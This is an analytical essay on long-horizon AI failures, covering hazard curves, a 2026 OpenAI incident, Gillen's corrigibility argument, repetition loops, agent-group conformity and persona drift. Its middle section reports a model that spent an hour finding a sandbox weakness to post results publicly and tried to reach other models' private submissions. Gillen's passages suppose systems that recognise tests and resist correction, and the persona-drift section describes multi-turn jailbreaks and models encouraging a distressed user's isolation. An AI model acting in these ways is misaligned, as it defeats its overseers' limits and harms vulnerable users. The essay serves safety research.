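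Hu and colleagues give an example that is more direct evidence that the history matters. One of the original models responded safely to a harmful request made in a single message, but drifted from neutral advice to unsafe instructions when the same request was spread over four turns. However, many of the test dialogues begin harmlessly and introduce the danger at a later turn, so a late failure in those may reflect the timing of the attack rather than the length of the conversation.

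### Three shapes of hazard

A larger experiment found that the shape of the hazard differs between models. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered a child one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and finish, or wait. An agent that waited to the end received two. The researchers recorded 84,540 runs with eight models and 64 combinations of instructions. The rules allowed an agent to take the marshmallow at any time, so finishing early was a failure to keep waiting, not disobedience.

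Averaged over the conditions, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first opportunity. A tester who saw only that step and assumed a constant hazard would predict that 72% would give in by the end. In fact 17.6% did, which means that the hazard averaged only about 0.7% per step after the first. The average conceals three patterns:

| Shape | Example models | When agents gave in |
|---|---|---|
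| Near-flat | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku | Rarely, at any step |
| Early spike | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-20B | Mostly in the first few steps |
| Two peaks | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small | Early, and again from about step 14 |

The boundaries between these groups are partly a matter of judgement. Qwen3-235B appears in the near-flat group in one passage of the paper and in the early-spike group in another.

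For a model with two peaks, a ten-step test would miss the second peak. That late rise could not occur if each agent's chance of giving in stayed constant, even if the chance differed between agents, so something must have changed during the runs. It could have been the accumulated text or the prompt's statement of how many of the 20 minutes had passed. Agents that gave in late mentioned tiredness or boredom more often, but Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing the way people talk about waiting.

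Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at each step by 8.65. Removing the assigned characters suppressed the early spike and flattened the hazard, but letting agents see what other agents had done made no measurable difference to how often they gave in. A hazard curve therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and a developer who changes them needs a new curve.

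### A model that kept trying

Some agents now work unattended for hours, far longer than 20 short steps take. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

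In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Researchers told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, the model worked for over an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to confine it. It then posted the results publicly on GitHub, following the contest's instructions. In another incident, it learned that other models had already solved its problem, and it tried to access their private submissions.

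A test that ended after half an hour would probably have missed the first incident, but the model had changed as well as the length of the run. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes OpenAI's explanation that earlier models "would simply stop and return to the user" when they met such a limit, whereas this one often kept trying. Long tests of the earlier models might also have found no problems, so the incidents do not show how much of the trouble came from the length of the runs. They also concern limits on what the model was allowed to do, and respecting such limits is close to corrigibility but differs from accepting an order to stop.

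OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents, retrained the model to keep track of users' instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines each session as a whole and can halt it. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause a model.

### Lake tests and ocean storms

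Jeremy Gillen doubts that repairs of this kind can make a system reliably corrigible. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he imagines a builder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake, as often as she likes, and must then promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. She quickly finds and fixes leaks, drag and poor handling under load. But no lake test strains the hull as a storm would, so fixing only the faults that appear on the lake would not make the ship strong enough. To keep her promise, she has to estimate the largest forces that waves can exert, calculate how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. She must also allow for salt, sea life, collisions and human error.

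In the same way, developers test an AI system while it has little control over its situation and has learned little since training. Gillen's storm comes later, when the system has helped to run ten large research projects, has designed improvements to itself that engineers approved, and has thought hard about why it does what it does. Flaws that did no harm earlier could then affect its goals. In his examples from human psychology, people may not notice a desire until they can fulfil it, or may drop habits that satisfied their parents and teachers once they examine them.

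Gillen argues that developers have no equivalent of the builder's wave calculations, and that their training methods make the problem worse. The easiest way to remove a fault is to train against examples of it. The bad behaviour disappears, but nobody knows whether its cause is gone or the system has only learned to pass the test. He therefore expects progress to stall once the visible faults are gone.

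Repeating a short test cannot show how a system behaves under conditions the test never includes. This problem is distinct from metastability. Enough days of testing on a lake would show how often a metastable ship capsizes in ordinary weather, but not how it would handle an ocean storm. Similarly, a tester with enough copies of the double well could measure its escape time at one level of noise, but she could not learn from those measurements whether the noise will later rise and make escapes far more frequent.

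An agent may start to fail at turn 50 because its context has filled up, or because users tend to set harder tasks by then. Both problems can produce the same graph of failures over time, but a longer test with the original tasks would reveal only the first.

### Replies to Gillen

One commenter replied that every field of safety engineering has to reason beyond the conditions it has tested, and does this by widening them gradually. A shipbuilder, for example, can take her ship out for half an hour on a calm day, return, and study the measurements before going further. Gillen answered that reasoning from safe tests to unsafe conditions requires a theoretical understanding that AI researchers do not yet have.

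Engineers can also speed up wear. They can corrode a joint in warm seawater until it has ten years' worth of rust, then measure its strength. This works because they know roughly how warmth affects rusting and how much force waves exert. Nobody has a comparable rule for converting a month of harsh testing of an AI agent into years of ordinary use.

Gillen considers a version of the gradual approach in which developers keep testing and retraining a system while it takes on more research. He expects it to fail because a system capable of such research may recognise a test and behave well during it. Reading the system's written reasoning might help, but he thinks many flaws would not appear there in advance because the system would not yet have detected them.

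Another commenter pointed out that a corrigible system could report a problem as soon as it began to notice one. Gillen accepted that this could happen when the change is gradual, but he expected many changes to be too sudden or too messy to catch. They compared this to losing religious faith, which often happens in stages. Gillen agreed that the comparison was decent and that an observer might sometimes intervene in time, but he added that each stage can involve a long build-up that the person does not acknowledge, followed by a quick change of mind. If AI systems change in this way, testers could see steady behaviour until shortly before the change, much as they would with a metastable system.

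The commenter who had recommended widening the conditions slowly also thought that more capable systems would be easier to keep on course. A system that knows it is uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask them, accept correction and study the evidence. Gillen replied that this reason disappears once the system believes it has learned enough. The commenter countered that a good reasoner would reopen the question if people were plainly frightened and trying to shut it down. If Gillen is right, such systems become more likely to resist correction as they learn, and tests early in their use are the least informative about that resistance.

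Gillen concludes that testing and fixing is "near guaranteed to fail". His argument about the lake does not support such a strong claim, because a lack of evidence about storms is not evidence that the ship will sink. For the rest of his case, he imagines how a system could pass every available test and still go wrong later. He admits that searching for flaws this way could make him overestimate the risk, though he thinks attachment to the intended design could also make people underestimate it. When a commenter asked why the system would be flawed in the first place, he answered that many different designs would pass the same tests, so developers cannot tell from the results which one they have built. The stable and metastable twins illustrate the same point. But we cannot infer how likely training is to produce a bad design from the number of bad designs that could pass, because training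 does not produce designs at random.

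## Escapes measured in repetition loops and in groups of agents

At a low sampling temperature, a language model sometimes repeats a phrase until it reaches its length limit. In one run, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote "He was a man of great wealth and power." over and over. The model can write something else at each repetition, so one can ask how long the loop lasts and what determines this.

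Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treated repetition loops as wells and measured how hard they are to leave. The mathematics is the same as for an escape from corrigible behaviour, although people want a model to escape a loop, whereas an escape from corrigible behaviour would be a failure.

### The gap between scores as a barrier

At sampling temperature T, the softmax rule gives a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Physicists use the same formula, with energy in place of −z, for the probability of finding a system in a given state. If the token that continues a loop scores Δ higher than a rival at some step, the rival's probability is exp(−Δ/T) times that of the loop token. This factor has the same form as exp(−ΔU/D) for the double well, with the score gap Δ as the barrier ΔU and the sampling temperature T as the noise D.

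As long as the loop continues, the text is known in advance, and so are all the scores. Let Sᵢ(T) be the sum of exp(−Δ/T) over all rival tokens at step i. The model stays in the loop at that step with probability 1/(1 + Sᵢ(T)), so for a loop of k tokens the probability of escape in one cycle is

r(T) = 1 − ∏ᵢ 1/(1 + Sᵢ(T)), for i from 1 to k.

At low temperature the smallest gap dominates, and the formula reduces to

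r(T) ≈ m · exp(−Δmin/T),

where m is the number of places in the cycle at which a rival comes that close. In Kramers' formula, the factor in front of the exponential depends on the curvature of the ground, because the particle has to climb. A model leaves a loop in a single draw, so the factor is just the number of exits.

### Forty prompts

Farid gave 40 short prompts to GPT-2 and to Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters. Each model wrote 320 tokens per prompt, always choosing the highest-scoring next token. Both ended in a loop on 37 of the 40 prompts, and the median loop was 23 tokens long in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia. The formula uses the scores from each step of one such run to calculate the escape probability at any temperature, so there is no need to wait for an escape. To check the calculation, Farid sampled from some of the loops 128 times each. The share of samples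 still looping was always within 0.07 of the calculated probability of staying in the loop.

If Arrhenius's law holds, a plot of log r against 1/T is a straight line at low temperature, and its slope gives the barrier. The slopes differed from the measured gaps by a median of 6.9% across 22 loops in GPT-2 and 5.7% across 21 loops in Pythia. Farid left out loops whose escape probability stayed above 1% at every temperature he tried.

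The good fit is to be expected, because the softmax formula implies Arrhenius's law at low temperature for any loop with fixed scores. Farid himself says that the result follows almost directly. But only measurement could show how high the barriers are, and it showed that they rise.

In GPT-2 the median barrier was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, these barriers make the closest rival about half as likely as the loop token, then 100 times less likely, then 1,400 times less likely. The twentieth-cycle figures come only from short loops, because 20 cycles fit into 320 tokens only if each is at most 16 tokens long. But the barrier rose between the second and sixth cycles in all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid compared, and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops. Each cycle adds another copy of the phrase to the context, and the model then gives the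 phrase a higher score.

A loop therefore becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, whereas a system that starts from its quasi-stationary distribution has a constant escape rate.

### Three ways a barrier can grow

Let r(c) be the probability of escape in cycle c. The probability of never escaping is the product of 1 − r(c) over all cycles, and it is above zero exactly when the r(c) add up to a finite number. Farid proved what this implies for three patterns of growth:

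- **Linear.** If the barrier rises by at least b in every cycle, exp(−Δ/T) shrinks each time by a factor of exp(−b/T) or more. The sum is finite, so at every temperature the loop has a positive chance of lasting for ever.
- **Saturating.** If the barrier levels off at a height Δ∞, the escape probability levels off too, at a value above zero. Escape is then certain, but at low temperature the mean wait grows as exp(Δ∞/T).
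- **Logarithmic.** If the barrier in cycle c is Δ₁ + γ ln c, then exp(−Δ/T) is proportional to c^(−γ/T). The sum is finite only if T is below γ. Below that temperature the loop may last for ever, and at or above it the loop must end.

The table shows three invented loops at a temperature of 0.5, each with one rival token per cycle. Their barriers are 2 + 0.25(c − 1), 2 + 0.6 ln c and 5 − 3 exp(−(c − 1)/10.5).

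| Growth of the barrier | Barrier in cycles 1, 3 and 5 | Still looping after 5 cycles | After 100,000 cycles | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.00, 2.50, 3.00 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Logarithmic | 2.00, 2.66, 2.97 | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Saturating | 2.00, 2.52, 2.95 | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Over five cycles, the barriers under the three growth laws differ by at most 0.17, and about 4% of loops escape under each law. A record this short is therefore consistent both with a trap that most loops never leave and with one that all loops eventually leave, after about 22,000 cycles on average. Counting escapes for longer would not help much, since at most another 2% of loops escape by the thirtieth cycle. But a tester who could read the scores would find a barrier at the thirtieth cycle of 9.3 under linear growth, 4.0 under logarithmic growth and 4.8 under saturating growth.

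### What the real loops did

Farid fitted all three curves to each measured loop. The saturating curve fitted best for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia, with typical final barriers of 4.2 and 3.6 respectively. The logarithmic curve fitted best for 8 loops in GPT-2 and 6 in Pythia, and the linear curve for 7 and 5.

A count of best fits over about a dozen cycles is weak evidence by itself, for the reason the table illustrates. But a model's scores are bounded, so no barrier can rise without limit. Farid also tracked the internal state from which the model computes its scores. In GPT-2, the median change in that state from one cycle to the next fell from 51% of the state's usual size in the first cycle to 1.3% in the twelfth. The state never repeats exactly, because the context keeps growing, but if it has almost stopped changing from cycle to cycle, so have the scores.

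If the barriers do saturate, no loop is permanent, and whether one counts as a trap depends on the horizon. Farid calculated the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving N cycles:

T½(N) ≈ Δ∞ / ln(mN/ln 2).

In GPT-2, the median temperature fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. At a temperature of 0.5, a typical loop would probably outlast a very short test but end during a long one. The figures for longer horizons are extrapolations, because a run of 320 tokens fits only about 14 cycles of median length. Farid assumed that the escape probability would stay constant after the last cycle in the run.

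The smallest gap alone was also not enough to predict these temperatures. It overestimated them by a median of 37% in GPT-2, because at a temperature near 0.5 the many tokens with larger gaps together add substantially to the chance of escape. The particle with one low exit and one wide one behaved similarly.

A model can also leave a loop without recovering from it. When Farid raised the temperature each time a loop began, the share of GPT-2 texts that ended in an exact loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The repeated phrases stayed in the context and continued to influence what came next. An agent whose context records that it once ignored an order might be just as hard to correct by changing the sampling alone, though Farid did not test this.

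Farid worked with small models. The typical final barrier rose from 3.0 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 4.8 in one with a billion, and he leaves open what happens in larger models. A newer reasoning model with 600 million parameters never fell into an exact loop, but at a low temperature it kept rechecking the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of 18 attempts used up their budget. The escape formula does not cover this trap, because the text never repeats exactly. Farid is the paper's only author, and an AI assistant helped him write and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable. He has released the code.

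### Sampling rules that close the exits

Farid's software could draw any token. Many systems instead use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and the token that continues the loop has a probability above 0.9 at every step, it is always the only token in the set and the loop never ends.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies when loops lock and how a penalty on repeated tokens affects this. A penalty of fixed size only raises the probability at which the loop locks. Subtracting 1 from the loop token's score raises that threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. Penalties that grow with each repetition work better, but in practice they all count repetitions over a limited stretch of text, so their size also has a maximum.

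Two copies of one model, one with top-p sampling and one without, could therefore repeat the same loop for a long time, even though only one of them could ever leave it. They would be a working example of the metastable agent and its stable twin.

### Sentences that persist in masked models

The growing context complicates the analysis of repetition loops. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied a process in which the text has a fixed length. They used models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Starting from a short text, they hid one position at random, let the model refill it, and repeated this thousands of times. Because the length is fixed, the number of possible texts is finite. Every token also has a nonzero probability at every position, so any text can eventually turn into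 any other, and no trap can be permanent.

With BERT at a temperature of 1, they ran 30 chains of 10,000 steps and looked for stretches in which the meaning of the text hardly changed. They found 17 of these traps, lasting from 150 to 4,950 steps, with an average of 671. In a text of 20 tokens, 671 steps are enough to refill every position more than 30 times. One trap, a row of full stops, raises the average, and the other 16 averaged about 400 steps. The traps took up only about 4% of all steps at this temperature.

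Some traps still held when observation ended. In another run, a sentence about "ornamental guacamole" in 20th-century England appeared by step 2,000 and was still there when the run ended at step 10,000. Text changes more slowly at lower temperatures, as Arrhenius's law would suggest. At a temperature of 0.1, a passage about rabies kept almost the same meaning for thousands of steps.

Sana and colleagues also proved a limit on the escape rate. Suppose that, at every position where a change would take the text out of the trap, the current token scores at least Δ more than any token that would do so. Then the probability of leaving in one step is at most

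(number of tokens in the vocabulary) · exp(−Δ/T).

The formula has the right form but is useless as an estimate here. For the row of full stops, the smallest gap was 7.46. The vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and the bound allows for every one of them being as likely an exit as the most likely one. It therefore can't rule out an escape at the first step, yet the trap lasted for 4,950 steps.

Only four of the 17 traps met the theorem's condition that every position hold the model's first choice. One of the four, a sentence about a theme song for Jesus Christ Superstar, lasted 650 steps. A sentence about points for winners and losers lasted 1,200 steps, even though the model would have preferred a different word in at least one place. Sana and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the sentence, which stayed fixed while single words varied. One chain moved among versions of a sentence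 about population density for over 3,000 steps. In a repetition loop, a single different token is an escape by definition, but in these traps it is more like a move part of the way out. A tester who measured only the weakest point of such a state would underestimate how long it lasts.

### A consensus that the agents would not have chosen

A group of agents can also be metastable as a whole. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents, with all the agents in a group running on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions. At every step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the others' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

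Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with the average of the others and with an outside field.

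De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opinion its model is biased against. This is a broad use of the word, since their pairs of opinions include pizza and pasta as well as political questions. None of the pairs concerns whether an agent should accept correction or shutdown.

In a large group, m settles where

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

If β is 1 or less, this equation has one solution. If β is larger and the leaning is weak, it has three, of which the outer two are stable and the middle one is the edge between their basins. As the leaning gets stronger, the middle solution moves towards the stable one on the disfavoured side, until they meet and disappear. At that point the curve on the right has a slope of exactly 1 where it touches the line, which gives the boundary

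|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

For β = 2 the boundary is at h = 0.27, so a group with h = 0.1 can settle either at m = 0.97, in line with its leaning, or at m = −0.93, against it. The dividing point between these two outcomes is m = −0.20, which in a group of 50 means that 30 agents hold the disfavoured opinion and 20 hold the favoured one. A larger majority for the disfavoured opinion tends to grow, and a smaller one tends to shrink.

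Gemma 3 27B leaned towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and groups that began evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, groups settled on either opinion, and when 45 did, nearly all settled on biological sex classification. With renewable energy against fossil fuels, the same model always came back to renewable energy. More than 60% of the pairs lay inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups in misaligned states, using 20 pairs for each model, and the boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned. Testing a single agent could not have found these states, because a single agent has no majority to follow.

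Five differently worded prompts all produced the S-shaped curve, but the wording moved some pairs across the boundary. Changing the sampling temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 hardly affected the curve in the two models tested. If the random choice of tokens were the main source of noise, a fivefold change in temperature should have altered the curve considerably, so most of the variation probably came from the shuffled lists.

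### How long the wrong consensus lasts

De Marzo and colleagues say that misaligned states can persist indefinitely, but their equation establishes this only for an infinitely large group. In a finite group that follows the S-shaped curve, every agent always has some chance of choosing the other opinion, and eventually enough of them will do so at about the same time for the group to escape. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the exponential factor in the mean escape time, calculated as for the double well, is about 2,600 for 50 agents and 7 million for 100. Doubling the group squares the factor, just as halving the noise does for the particle.

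The real groups may differ from the fitted curve because seven of the nine models ran with top-p sampling at p = 0.95 and a temperature of 0.2. With two possible answers, these settings completely exclude the lower-scoring one if it trails by 0.6 points. The consensus is therefore permanent if a unanimous list always gives the majority opinion such a lead, but only long-lived if it nearly always does. A fitted curve could not distinguish between these two cases.

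Outside pressure can end a consensus much sooner. De Marzo and colleagues added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, then later removed them. With the Gemma pair on gender and sex, 35 stubborn agents moved the group of 50 to the opposite opinion, and it stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

Stubborn agents change the majority that the others see, and the group switches sides when its current consensus is no longer a solution of the altered equation. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, this takes 15 stubborn agents for every 50 ordinary ones. Six stubborn agents on the other side would then be enough to switch the group back, because the models already lean their way. De Marzo and colleagues measured thresholds close to the predicted ones, and report that fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough in some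 cases.

Groups were less susceptible in other experiments. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn shifted the average opinion by at most 0.15. The stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement, and with one small model the share of groups that reached a consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. This does not flatly contradict De Marzo and colleagues, since many of their groups would also need more than 10% to tip. But in the same 2026 experiments, groups built on four of eight models came to agree on false claims without any stubborn agents, so a group can also drift to a bad consensus through its models' own tendencies.

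The horizon affects these thresholds too. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the critical share of committed agents as the smallest that overturns a consensus in at least half of 200 runs before the simulation ends. In a longer simulation, a smaller minority has more time to overturn the consensus by chance, so the critical share should fall as the horizon grows, much as the locking temperature of a loop does. The effect should be weaker in large groups, where chance matters less. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that, in groups of 100 to 10,000 agents, takeover by a committed minority became more predictable as the groups got larger.

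## Persona drift in long conversations

A language model first learns to predict all kinds of text, so it can write as a pirate or a doctor. Developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. The model can still produce the other characters, and the context affects which one it produces. A long conversation can therefore move the model away from the assistant character without changing its weights, which is called persona drift.

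Persona drift could weaken a model's readiness to accept correction if that readiness is part of the assistant character. The measurements below cover tone, identity, harmful answers and adherence to instructions, but not whether a drifted model still stops when told to.

### Instructions that fade

An early experiment tested personas that users assign to a model rather than its default persona. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "Always reply in French". To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a set question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the copy's system prompt. In 200 conversations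 with LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

Li and colleagues suspected that persona drift came from attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model computes the next one. In one part of a smaller model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This drop accompanied the drift, but they offer it only as a possible cause.

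*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises later work in which, as conversations went on, models forgot users' constraints and returned to their default way of responding. On that evidence, models end up in their default character, though they can also leave it.

### Finding the assistant inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They located characters in this space in four steps:

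1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five prompts for each, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently.
2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the role, and they discarded the answers that didn't.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each role, and did the same for the model answering as itself.

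They then found the direction along which the roles differed most. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The arrangement was nearly the same in all three models. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's point minus the average of the role points. A model's position on this axis measures how assistant-like its activations are.

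Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more often gave themselves human names or life stories. They also pushed two base models, which had no assistant training, towards the assistant end, and these models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. This suggests that the axis probably exists before assistant training.

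The axis need not be the only way to describe the character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but treats it only as a measuring scale. Lu and colleagues themselves think a straight line misses part of what makes up the assistant.

### Which conversations move a model

To see how position changes during use, Lu and colleagues had a more capable model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted much further away. The pattern was the same across all three tested models and all three models that played the user.

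Well-defined tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions kept a model near the assistant end. Messages that led to replies further from that end included demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, requests to write in a particular author's voice, and emotional disclosures.

The latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend more on the current message than on shifts accumulated over earlier turns. If each message had shifted the model from its previous position, the message should have predicted the movement well. Earlier turns may still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user writes next.

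### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

A model in another character is not necessarily dangerous. To measure the risk, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. Models tended to give harmful answers more often the further an opening had moved them from the assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. These openings used assigned roles, so the correlations may differ when a model drifts without one.

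The remedy Lu and colleagues propose is activation capping, which stops the position from falling below a threshold τ. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on it. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to τ and leaves the other directions unchanged. The best threshold τ was near the assistant's average position. The formula was applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

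Lu and colleagues tested capping on persona-based jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character willing to comply. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few scores slightly. They chose the setting by comparing many on these same tests, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones. The jailbreaks worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on the unmodified models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60% cut.

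### Three ways a conversation goes wrong

Lu and colleagues distinguish three sources of drift. The first is a single prompt written to change the character. Their opening message told Qwen to be a broker of insider information, which immediately moved its position far from the assistant's range. Qwen then answered several unethical requests. When the user turned to ordinary requests for explanations, its position moved back into that range, and Qwen refused to answer a question about fake passports in half of the reruns.

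A user can also escalate slowly. In a conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen gave cautious answers at first. As the user kept rejecting them and suggesting that something more was going on, Qwen's position moved away from the assistant persona. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was confirming the user's theories and calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Its position stayed far from the assistant persona for the rest of the conversation.

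The third source can change the model without anyone intending to. In two conversations, one with Qwen and one with Llama, a distressed user confided in the model and grew attached to it. Both models drifted slowly, until Qwen promised lasting companionship and encouraged the user's isolation, and Llama endorsed a wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, both models offered support but suggested contact with other people.

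A test for malicious prompts would cover the first source and perhaps part of the second. It would miss the third, because no single message in such a conversation has to look like an attack. In these case studies, though, a person or another model played the vulnerable user, and the three models studied were neither frontier models nor trained to reason before answering.

### Studies in which drift levels off

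Drift can stop before a conversation ends. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that keeps to its goal. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more.

In one experiment, three small and medium-sized open models had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three formal bullet points, while later messages asked for a chattier tone and personal anecdotes. Over eight turns, each model's divergence fluctuated around its own level and did not keep growing. In a second experiment, models played customers of an online shop or an airline for about ten turns, and the divergence again stayed within a narrow band. Reminding these models of their goal at turns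 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force holds the divergence near its level. They fitted the equation

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise,

where D(t) is the divergence at turn t, and found a negative b in every case. But a negative b doesn't require a restoring force. Suppose D were a fresh random draw at every turn, unconnected with the turn before. A high value would usually precede a lower one, and b would be −1. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.95 and −1.25. The lowest, −2.44, would multiply the distance from the supposed equilibrium by −1.44 at each turn, so the divergence would swing ever more widely instead of settling. The experiment shows a level that stayed roughly flat for eight turns, which is weaker than showing that a model returns to it after a disturbance.

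A flat divergence could also hide some drift. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test, so any drift the two shared would partly cancel out.

For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected much longer records from 57 sessions in which programmers used AI coding agents for real work. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it preferred, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner, for example by disclaiming preferences. The researchers compared this score with the score for answers given after meaningless text of the same length.

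In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the meaningless text. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Compaction, which Yue blamed for removing her instruction, changed the shift by only 0.03 points on average. A reminder of about 78 tokens returned nearly every model to the assistant manner, although comparison prompts suggested that the reminder worked as a general reset.

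The measured size of the shift depends heavily on which model judges it. In the larger study, five judge models disagreed on whether the average shift was positive, though they agreed more on which models shifted more. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted.

| Study | What it measured | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Adherence to an added instruction | 8 rounds | Steady decline |
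| Lu and colleagues | Position on the Assistant Axis | Up to 15 turns | Large drift in two areas out of four |
| Dongre and colleagues | Difference from GPT-4.1's probabilities | 8 to about 10 turns | Roughly level |
| Ding and colleagues | Assistant manner when asked personal questions | 28 to 2,484 user turns | Early shift, then a slight decline |

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model can move away from its starting point and then stay at the new level, so levelling off does not contradict drift. Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models in character, but they measured replies to coding questions, which themselves favour the assistant character. Ding and colleagues found a shift during coding when they interrupted it to ask about preferences. The evidence does count against the idea that drift always grows with conversation length.

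### Where conversations between models end up

When two models talk to each other, no human user brings them back to a task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and others between different models. Claude Opus debated only itself, for ten turns. They converted each response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies of one model began in a shared region, but each model ended in a region of its own. The pattern remained when the copies had no sides to defend, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated.

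Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins" and score how separate they are. The score for model A divides the average squared distance between its final responses and those of the nearest other model, B, by the spread of A's own final responses. It ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, so it was above one for every model. They interpret this as a sign of separation, but a score above one is guaranteed. If W is a model's spread (the average squared distance from its centre) and d is the distance between the two centres, the score equals

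(W_A + W_B + d²) / W_A = 1 + (W_B + d²)/W_A.

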